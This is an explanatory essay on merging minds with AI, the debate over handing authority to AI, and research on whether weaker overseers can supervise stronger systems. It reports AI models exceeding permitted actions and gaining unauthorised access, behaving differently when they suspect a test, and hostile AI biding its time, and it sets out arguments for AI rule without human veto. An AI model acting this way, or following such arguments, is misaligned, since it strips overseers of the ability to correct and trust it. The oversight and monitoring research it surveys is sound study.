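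The AI part of a merged mind might also end up making the decisions. Musk's answer is that people would supply the will. He points out that the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, is much cleverer than the limbic system, which drives emotion and appetite, yet spends much of its effort satisfying it. AI could serve them both in the same way. This shows that the cleverer part of a mind need not take over. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together and die together, whereas a company would supply the AI part and could change it with an update. In his 2017 essay, Altman admitted that he found it very hard to resist what algorithms pushed him to do, and those algorithms reached him only through a screen.

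In Bashkansky's optimistic picture of 2027, she looks at a graph, feels vaguely confused by its labels, and goes on with her morning. Software puts the feeling into words as an instruction, based on its prediction of what she would say, and sends it to an AI agent without asking her. The software would usually be right, but after a few years she might be unable to tell which instructions she had decided on and which it had predicted.

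The person could stay in control even if the AI part did nearly all of the thinking, just as a judge can end a long trial with one word. But they would need to be able to notice a bad decision, overrule it and switch the AI part off. After thirty years of thinking with its help, they might find that as hard as the banks in the earlier example found going back to human judgment.

A person who merged with AI might also stop caring about those who had not. Vinge asked what fellow feeling a mind could have for its original self once it had grown vastly greater. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even a successful merger would mean the disappearance of humanity. Musk no longer seems to count on people staying in charge. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he expects them to become "like pet Labradors", although he still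 backs technology to amplify the brain. In October he said that humanity serving as a biological bootloader for machine intelligence could be a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

### Reasons to refrain

Some people would refuse enhancement even if it helped them control AI. The most practical reason is safety. A paralysed person may gain enough from brain surgery to justify the risk, while a healthy person has less to gain and more to lose.

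Consent is a harder problem, because an embryo cannot agree to anything and its descendants would inherit any edits. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that children whose parents had designed them might not see their lives as their own. But parents already shape their children in many ways without their consent, and no child agrees to the genes they get by chance. The objection is also weaker against embryo selection, which does not change the chosen embryo's genes.

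Others worry about equality. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights rest on a belief in a shared human nature, which enhancement could undermine. People already have equal rights despite large differences in ability, but those differences are small compared with the ones that keeping pace with AI would require.

Many people want to stay as they are. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this preference: anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good and, if not, why the present level is best. The test identifies people who are merely used to things as they are. But someone can value continuity without thinking the present level is ideal, much as they might keep speaking their grandparents' language when another would be more useful.

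The wish to avoid enhancement is common. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of American adults said they would not want a brain implant that let them process information much faster and more accurately. Americans may be more willing to enhance their children. Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in 2023 that 38% of Americans would probably screen embryos to improve a child's chance of attending a top college, if they were already having IVF and the test was free and safe.

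If AI kept advancing and only some people enhanced themselves, those who refused would have to rely on the goodwill of minds they could no longer understand. At best, Vinge hoped, they would be treated kindly and perhaps given the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". That appearance alone would not give them control, because they could not reverse a decision that their supposed slaves wanted to keep.

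## The case for handing authority to AI on purpose

Some people think lasting human control is the wrong aim. They favour a handover, in which people deliberately give AI lasting authority over society's direction once it has shown that it makes better decisions than they do and cares about their interests. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, reports that supporters often use self-driving cars to make their case. Once statistics show that AI drives more safely than people, they say, people should drive far less, if at all. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If AI drivers would prevent nine in ten of those deaths, each year's delay in adopting them would result in more than a million preventable deaths.

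Supporters apply this reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention, and some also apply it to government. Human leaders start wars, and a dictator can misrule a country for decades. On this view, if an AI system would reliably do better, people who refuse to give it authority share the blame for the harm it would have prevented.

### Better decisions than people make

The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes one of the fullest cases in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written during a visit to the research organisation Forethought. It starts from the possibility that AI could surpass people in virtue as well as intelligence. Human evolution was indifferent to morality, whereas developers can train AI to be honest and compassionate. AI is also faster, which would matter if technology changed too quickly for important decisions to wait for a person.

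Bentham's Bulldog points out that nearly every past society did things that now look monstrous, such as torturing prisoners or persecuting people for their religion, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. We may be wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, for example, and our descendants may mistreat digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers and could vastly outnumber people. Advice from AI might not be enough to prevent such errors, since many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it.

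Bentham's Bulldog has in mind an AI that would look for moral truths and act on them. If there are none, it would decide like a parliament in which each moral theory had seats in proportion to how many people would accept it after careful reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without this guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. The argument depends heavily on these guesses. Someone who thinks that a peaceful, prosperous world run by people would already achieve most of what matters would see much less to gain from a handover.

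Other supporters of handover are only resigned to it. The AI builder who told Teslo that nobody can now stop superintelligence also said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover but agrees that every other plan he knows for living with superintelligence is at least as bad or would soon fail. He concludes that nobody should build superintelligence, but that option isn't open to people who insist that AI progress continue.

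### From a guardian to full discretion

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered critics of handover in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". He thinks putting aligned AI in positions of control could plausibly serve people's interests best. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Alexander's five versions of handover as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

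The first name recalls the Turkish army, which long saw itself as guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed elected governments several times. A guardian AI would leave everyday politics to people and step in only when it thought the constitution was in danger. The next two names suggest AI in familiar offices, as a president or as a group of systems that deliberate. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves the rest to them. In the last version, which Teslo takes to be Alexander's favourite, once people are convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

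Even the guardian would have a great deal of power. People would run the country day to day, but the AI would make the final decision in a crisis. The Turkish army decided for itself when the republic was in danger, and an AI strong enough to stop a government could do the same.

Teslo calls *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the most concrete account of handover. In the scenario, humanity hands over authority only after the ten-year delay, which leaves time for work on alignment. It also makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The powers enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", similar to the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other. By the time superintelligence arrives, no company has a lead long enough to choose the new ruler by itself.

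The delay makes a handover safer but weakens people's position beforehand. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Duvenaud argues that governments respect people mainly because they need them. If he is right, most Americans would have lost that protection years before anyone asked them to approve a transfer of authority.

Bentham's Bulldog would also require AI to meet several conditions first. People would need strong evidence that it was not scheming, and it would have to be good at moral philosophy, have stable preferences and remain willing to revise its values. It would have to prove itself on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advise people on high-stakes decisions before it made most of them itself. Bentham's Bulldog thinks Claude is not yet coherent enough to be president, but would generally make better decisions than most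 presidents if it were coherent enough.

### People who would welcome replacement

Supporters of handover want AI to look after people. Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the belief that AI should succeed people as rulers of the Earth even if it tramples on their interests. A successionist could accept human extinction. Parekh reports that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

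Ginevra Lily Davis argues in "The Silicon Man", an essay in *Arena* magazine, that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. "Man evolved to mine the silicon," she writes. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better replaced them. Musk now seems to accept this possibility, although Teslo says Musk first took an interest in AI to fight the successionism of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google.

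If all that matters is how much knowledge or happiness the universe contains, it makes no difference whether people or machines have it. But nobody knows whether machines can be happy, and a universe full of machines that felt nothing would contain no happiness. Even if they could be happy, eight billion people would die for the benefit of beings that do not yet exist.

The two views can also overlap. Alexander's version of handover puts human interests first, but Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to consider the interests of digital minds too, and prefers a "worthy successor" to an "eternal hominid kingdom". An AI that counted every mind equally might decide against people whenever enough digital minds stood to gain. Before handing over authority, people would therefore have to decide whether they wanted AI to put them first or treat all minds impartially.

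### The dispute of November 2026

Teslo published *Handing over humanity* on 11 November, arguing that even the happy version of handover looks much closer to a dystopia. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, and that it is more common among people in core roles at the laboratories. The estimate is rough, since it comes from a few weeks of conversations. On 16 November, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote on X that everyone thinking about AI needed to know the word "handoverism".

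Castro reports that Sam Altman also rejected a gradual handover that month, calling it a "terrible idea" at The New York Times' DealBook Summit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a cure for cancer in return for "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch".

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that people should not accept handing society over to AI. He was responding to Anthropic's breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem, which he saw as a sign of what superintelligence would bring. According to *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he also found it hard to imagine people controlling unrestrained recursive self-improvement.

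Mills published her Axios report three days later. Citing unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, she wrote that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also described an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that gave Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Ball, whose "silent consensus" refers to much the same belief as the one Mills attributed to the employees, told her that this belief was extremely common in AI safety circles.

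Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, however efficient. But he distinguished government from particular tasks that AI could do from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought one such task, recursive self-improvement, might need limits. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Axios stood by its report.

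Amodei's earlier remarks are mixed evidence. In February, he told The New York Times that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which fits the line he drew in November if he meant driving or surgery. The Straits Times also quotes his 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and order people around. This sounds less alarming in Mills's longer account, where he was discussing research groups in which AI might take the professor's place. But in an essay that year, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, which would ordinarily count as a public decision.

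Mowshowitz thought the denial fit Amodei's other public statements, and doubted that the slide, which dates from 2023, had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and said that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Parekh, for instance, lists the co-founder Tom Brown as expecting a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview. The companies also had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had listed on the stock market a week earlier, and its rivals stood to gain if the public came to see it as the company that wanted machines in charge.

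### Checking benevolence first

Supporters of handover need some way to tell a benevolent AI from one that behaves well only until it has power. Suppose people initially think an AI is benevolent with probability p, and that a deceptive AI would pass all their tests with probability f. If a benevolent AI always passes, then the chance that an AI that has passed is benevolent is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

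If p is 80% and one deceptive AI in ten would pass the test, a pass raises people's confidence to about 98%. If every deceptive AI would pass because it can tell a test from real use, a pass leaves their confidence at 80%, and more tests of the same kind do not help.

Bentham's Bulldog would therefore also study the AI's internal workings to learn what motivates it, and would hand over authority in stages as the evidence improved. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to find out fairly soon after advanced AI arrives whether they have solved alignment, partly because a hostile superintelligence might kill them. But a hostile AI that needed people's trust would have a reason to wait, so people's survival before a handover is weak evidence of what would happen after it.

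The AI's moral judgment would be even harder to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best of them, but also expects the best possible future to look "bizarre and alien" to people today. A wise AI and a subtly misaligned one might therefore both propose something that appalled nearly everyone. People could ask the AI to explain itself, but they could not tell from a persuasive explanation which kind of AI they had.

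Another proposed safeguard is to require the leading AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan before it takes effect, while human and AI investigators watch for collusion. This would make it harder for one company to install an AI that served its own interests. It would do less to catch an error that all the systems shared.

### Competence and the right to rule

Even a benevolent AI would not automatically have a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that knowing best gives someone authority. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but this doesn't entitle the doctor to lock up the patient's cigarettes.

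Bentham's Bulldog replies that democracies already limit who makes decisions. They elect representatives, stop children from voting, and don't ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments to develop. On this view, democracy may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. If AI made much better decisions and billions of beings benefited, that could justify people losing their votes.

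But voters can dismiss their representatives and children grow up, whereas a permanent handover would treat adults as children indefinitely. The cancer example also works because nearly everyone agrees on the aim. When a town chooses between a hospital and a park, the choice depends partly on what its people want, which they work out partly by voting.

Bentham's Bulldog also opposes letting people veto AI's decisions, comparing this to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But the beginner and Carlsen would agree on what counts as winning. A veto that people used only in emergencies would do little harm if the AI was good, and could save them if it wasn't. The comparison is stronger against a veto that people used often, especially if they had to decide quickly.

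Some objections concern what people would become. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that even a good despot would leave people passive, because they would have no part in deciding their own affairs. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes a friend who had never tried to set a record in the game Pokémon Blue, asked Claude to find a faster way through it, and had a new world record within a couple of days. Zhou felt the same way about this as about Alexander's godlike AI.

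Some supporters of handover look instead to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, science fiction in which benevolent AI "Minds" run a civilisation and its people live well. Many people already live happily without any political power, so a good life under AI is easy to imagine. But Mill worried about a whole society living without political power for generations, and novels aren't evidence of whether it would stay happy.

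### Who would have agreed to it?

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the race to build machines that replace people, and thinks voters would reject it given the chance. Williams says handover is extremely unpopular with the public. Maryland governor Wes Moore, who may run for president, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

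A referendum would help, but it could represent only the country that held it. An AI powerful enough to govern one country well would probably affect all the others. People not yet born would also have to live with the result.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a handover could happen without a special vote if digital minds gained economic and political rights and became so numerous that they made nearly all the decisions. Supporters can present this as a continuation of the liberal tradition, which has gradually given the vote to people who once lacked it. But nobody could manufacture those voters. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company that ran 51 million copies of one system could create a majority whose values it had chosen. Governments could protect digital minds from cruelty without giving each copy a vote.

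Bentham's Bulldog also compares a handover to each generation leaving society to the next without knowing what the next will do with it. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who wants today's values to last forever. But it is imperfect, because no company trains a whole generation of children, and children have bodies and needs much like their parents'.

The most generous offer to those who object is to divide the universe. People would control the solar system and a large share of resources, and AI would decide what to do with the rest. Many people might accept this, since few intend to do anything with distant galaxies. But AI would be much more powerful than they are, and they would have to rely on it to keep the agreement.

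### Taking authority back

If a handover comes early, Bentham's Bulldog wants a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, that would let people retake control. The proposal also has developers train the AI to be wary of locking in its own values. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that human rule is any easier to reverse than AI rule, because people have often kept harmful institutions for centuries.

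People who stay in charge can still hand over authority later, but after a handover they can take it back only if the AI lets them. The legal process therefore works only with an AI that is already trustworthy. Human rule has a similar problem if a dictator acquires an obedient robot army, so keeping people in charge doesn't always leave more choices open. It is safer while people can still remove those who govern them.

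A right to take back authority would also undermine one of Bentham's Bulldog's main reasons for the handover. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to be most useful where people resist the right decision, for example over wild animals, but those decisions are also the most likely to make people want their authority back. The AI may therefore have to avoid its most unpopular reforms to keep its authority. Removing the right would solve that problem, but people would lose their protection against a mistake.

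### Many small delegations

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear enough for one self-driving car, because the passenger chooses where to go and the city can still ban the car. It is harder to apply when AI decides which patients a hospital treats first or which neighbourhoods the police patrol. These are bounded tasks, but they involve choosing whose needs come first. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will still understand finance, politics or science. That could happen without people ever agreeing to let AI govern.

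Bentham's Bulldog welcomes a gradual handover but thinks it would still include identifiable decisions, because completing it would eventually require giving AI control of the legal system. People could then check whether the AI met their conditions, but by that time they might have little real choice. A parliament, like the banks in the earlier example, could keep its legal right to decide while depending on AI to write its laws.

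Pressure to delegate can also come from within organisations. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who says that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal. The computer scientist Boaz Barak would respond by using AI to monitor other AI and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

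Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI #197* that saying "handover is not the plan" does not give a company a plan. Companies that reject handover still have to say which decisions they will keep for people, and what they will do when a competitor gains by delegating those decisions to AI. Otherwise AI could end up with the same authority without anyone checking whether it meets even the conditions that supporters of handover would set.

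## Whether weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems

The plan to use trusted AI to check more capable AI depends on whether a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system, which researchers can test, at least on a small scale. In the tests so far, the weaker overseer does very well when fixed rules settle whether an answer is right, but much worse when it has to work out whether a more capable system is deceiving it.

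### Why checking can be easier than doing

Checking is often easier than doing because the checker does not have to search for an answer. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a completed grid in a minute or two, even if they could not have solved it.

Making sure that something contains no flaws is harder than confirming a flaw someone has pointed out, because the checker also has to search. An auditor who wants to rule out fraud at a company may have to examine thousands of invoices, but if somebody points out a forged one, the auditor can confirm it by calling the supplier. Scalable oversight similarly has AI search for flaws and people confirm what it finds.

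The simplest method is an AI critic, which reads another system's work and points out mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic to review computer code. When an AI's code contained naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to a human's in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, though less often when it worked with a person. Such false alarms waste people's time and lead them to ignore warnings.

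In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. They hoped lies would be easier to expose than to defend, since an honest debater can show the judge the exact step where the other side's argument fails. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, against 60% without any help. However, the judges' disadvantage was a lack of information rather than ability. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges and debaters the same information in another 2024 study, the results were mixed.

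People can also break a task into parts small enough to judge. To check an AI's summary of a long book, they could compare a summary of each chapter with the chapter, then compare the overall summary with the chapter summaries. This works badly when the problem is in how the parts fit together. For example, each clause of a contract may look fair on its own, even though two of them together let one side leave without paying.

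### What a proof checker can do

The clearest success is in mathematics. An early example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind AI system that solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants had fully solved. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

People can accept such a proof without following AlphaProof's reasoning, but they have to trust the program that checks Lean proofs and make sure that the Lean version of the problem matches the original. An Olympiad problem is short enough for experts to compare the two. The checking program could never have found the proof, but it can still check each step against fixed rules, and it will reject an invalid step however clever the system that wrote it. A weak overseer can therefore supervise a much stronger system if the task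 allows this kind of check and the checking program has no bugs.

A mathematician can reject a wrong proof before anyone relies on it, but most decisions in business and politics can't be checked this way. Suppose an AI adviser recommends that a city close one of its hospitals. Nobody can write down in a formal language what would make this the right decision, partly because the city's residents disagree about it. The effects on health may take ten years to appear, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened if the hospital had stayed open. A company that only wants profit has a simpler aim, but it too may wait years to find out whether a merger was a mistake, and by then the merger has done its damage.

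Some of these decisions can become easier to check. A finance ministry could ask its AI adviser to forecast tax receipts every quarter and compare each forecast with the actual receipts. A long run of accurate forecasts would be a good reason to believe the next one, but a much weaker reason to accept the adviser's plan to redesign the whole tax system, because the plan's results would arrive too late to check in the same way.

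Computer programs are harder to check than mathematical proofs but easier to check than policy advice. A company can prove that its payroll software follows a written specification, but the proof does not show that the specification includes everything the company wanted. Kapoor and colleagues found that AI is already better at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones, so people may get much reliable mathematics and software from AI long before they can safely rely on its judgment about policy.

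### Tests with a measured gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change as the system it oversees becomes more capable. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", usually the weaker model, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. From the results, they calculated a rating for each model in each role, as chess organisations do for players. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

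p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. A Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

They took their measure of each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a model's skill in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model played perfectly.

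A simple counting game fitted this pattern. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can get to the next of these numbers, and eventually to 21, whatever the opponent does. Once a model has discovered this, more intelligence does not improve its play.

Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble real oversight more closely. They estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points higher. With a lead that large, voters would prefer the stronger system's answer about ten times out of eleven.

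| Game | What happens | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A judge hears two debaters and chooses an answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a harmful flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but at this gap its judge does hardly better than chance, since picking answers at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, random play would almost never win, so an overseer that succeeds 10% of the time is doing better than chance, though it is still far too unreliable to depend on.

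More encouragingly, greater general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis in Debate, Mafia and Wargames. It helped the Houdinis more in Backdoor Code, but mainly because more capable models were better at writing a flawed program that still worked. The Guards were no worse at finding the flaws in these programs than in those written by weaker models. People who design oversight can therefore improve their chances by choosing arrangements in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the deceiver.

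### How errors build up along a chain

The rates in the table already account for a chain of overseers, in which each system that passes becomes the Guard for a more capable one. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps from the curves for single games, without running the chains themselves. They assumed that a failure at any step makes the whole chain fail.

A small example shows why more steps can either help or hurt. Suppose people trust one system and want to check another whose general rating is 400 points higher. Suppose also that general ability helps both roles equally, but that the game gives the Guard a head start over a Houdini of the same general ability. The formula then gives these chances that the whole chain succeeds:

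| Guard's head start | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 300 points | 36% | 41% | 33% |
| 600 points | 76% | 83% | 80% |

In the middle row, with two steps, each Guard is 100 points ahead of its opponent in the game and wins 64% of the time, so both Guards win about 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64). With four steps, each Guard wins 76% of the time, but all four win only 33% of the time. If the Guard has no head start, every extra step makes failure more likely.

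Engels and colleagues found the same pattern over a much wider range. In some hypothetical games that favour the Guard, a chain raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. In games that favour the Houdini, a single step is best but usually not good enough. They also point out that people may have to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of AI needed its own chain, and each chain had the 83% chance in the bottom row, the chance that all of them held would fall below half by the fourth generation.

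The games are much simpler than real oversight. The models deceived because the researchers told them to, and a model that escapes in a story may behave differently with real computers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, well behind those that companies use now. The study is therefore better evidence that a wide gap between overseer and system makes oversight harder than it is of how often oversight would fail at any particular gap today.

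### One AI watching another

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use inside their own companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. The paper calls for independent evaluators to check, among other things, that the monitors cover every place where agents work, would notice an agent acting against its developer, and can themselves be trusted.

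Without AI, people could not read enough of what advanced systems do to supervise them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search the company ran after test environments that should have been isolated turned out to be connected to the internet. It searched about 481 million records of what its models had done for cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes a record, the review would have taken one person more than 400 years of full-time work. Claude found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious.

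An earlier search of about 141,000 records missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of records from systems with internet access. Anthropic discovered the missing set while gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator, about seven months after the missed incident took place in January. The larger search is reassuring, but it used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude models, so a blind spot they share could affect both the conduct and the review.

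Investigators can estimate how much a monitor misses by testing it on cases that people have already identified. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a monitor that looks for models cheating in tests. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as minimums, because the monitor may miss other cases. Even a monitor that catches every known kind of cheating may miss a kind that nobody has thought of.

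### Why monitoring is getting harder

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of the best evidence comes from the text in which a model reasons through a task before it acts. A monitor that reads this text may learn what the model is planning, not just what it has already done.

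Overseers can use this source of evidence only as long as models need to write their reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports a test in which AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. In the earlier tests, no model had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the change is large.

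Newer models can also better control what their written reasoning contains, although they do this less reliably over very long texts. AISI tested this with explicit instructions, so the result shows what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

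The institute had expected something like this. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examined how people oversee AI and how their methods might stop working. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the findings, which draw partly on interviews with 25 experts. Existing methods largely work for today's systems, but the study identifies more than twenty ways they could get worse, and newer methods are not yet ready to replace them.

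The experts disagreed about whether developers will adopt designs that reason entirely inside the model, with no readable text. Developers could refuse to build them, but they would give up any advantage in speed or ability that the designs offered. The experts also disagreed about whether monitoring a system's actions would be enough to prevent harm. If it would, losing the written reasoning would matter less. A bank, for example, can block a suspicious payment without knowing why somebody made it. But blocking suspicious actions would do little about harm that builds up over many ordinary ones, as it did with the banks' loans.

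Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity directly, which would help if its written reasoning became useless. A model has less direct control over this activity than over its words. But people can't use a pattern of activity as evidence until they know what it means, and they understand only a small part of what happens inside a large model.

### Models that suspect a test

Before releasing a model, a company tests how the model behaves when given a chance to do something wrong. The tests are informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

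A figure that high could make good test results much less reassuring. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test situations. If it would act the same way in real use, its testers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of similar situations (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). But if the model suspected that 960 of the situations were tests, and the testers count only the other 40, they can rule out only rates above about 7.5%.

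That calculation is deliberately harsh, because a model that suspects a test may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. But the model may have been suspicious in some of the 40 cases without mentioning it.

This uncertainty has already led to a disagreement about real models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had permitted in 9 of 43 runs during AISI's tests, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models later behaved better in tests. Better training or greater awareness of being tested could each produce these results, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which was responsible.

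Testers can try to find out whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test by making their scenarios more realistic or by studying how it behaves in ordinary use. They can also try to reduce the suspicion directly. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This is better evidence than another ordinary test, although the researchers could not be sure they had removed all of the suspicion or changed nothing else.

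### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies must use all this evidence to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models it had in mid-July, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would reduce the harm if the company was wrong. Among the limitations it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment. This is a small example of AI helping people to judge AI, though the review was hardly independent.

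In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR evaluators Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

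Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report by Anthropic, which could redact their review or stop them from publishing it, though it made no redactions. METR had much greater access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

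If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that protection weakens as models become more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated a similar risk "very low", one step below the rating in the 2026 report. To keep the risk low as abilities grow, a company would need stronger evidence from its alignment work or its monitoring, and METR found both inadequate. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also finds that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to oversee it.

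### Beyond the best human experts

The evidence shows that people can supervise present models well enough to catch many failures, especially when AI helps them search. It also shows that people miss some failures for months, and that their supervision depends on features of current models that are already weakening. How well people could supervise a superintelligence is much harder to test, because experimenters can score an overseer only if they know the right answer independently. Khan and colleagues could check answers against the stories, and in the code game the researchers knew which programs contained a flaw. In 2022, Bowman and other researchers proposed studying models that know more than ordinary people by having non-experts supervise them and experts mark the results. A superintelligence would exceed the experts too, so nobody could mark the results reliably outside fields like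 mathematics.

Predictions about such a system therefore must extend today's curves well beyond the data, and the curves could bend in favor of either side. Engels and colleagues assumed that neither side's skill would level off. If overseers can reach perfect play, as in the counting game or in checking a Lean proof, a more intelligent opponent gains nothing from its extra ability. But if deception keeps improving after overseers reach their limit, even a very long chain would eventually fail.

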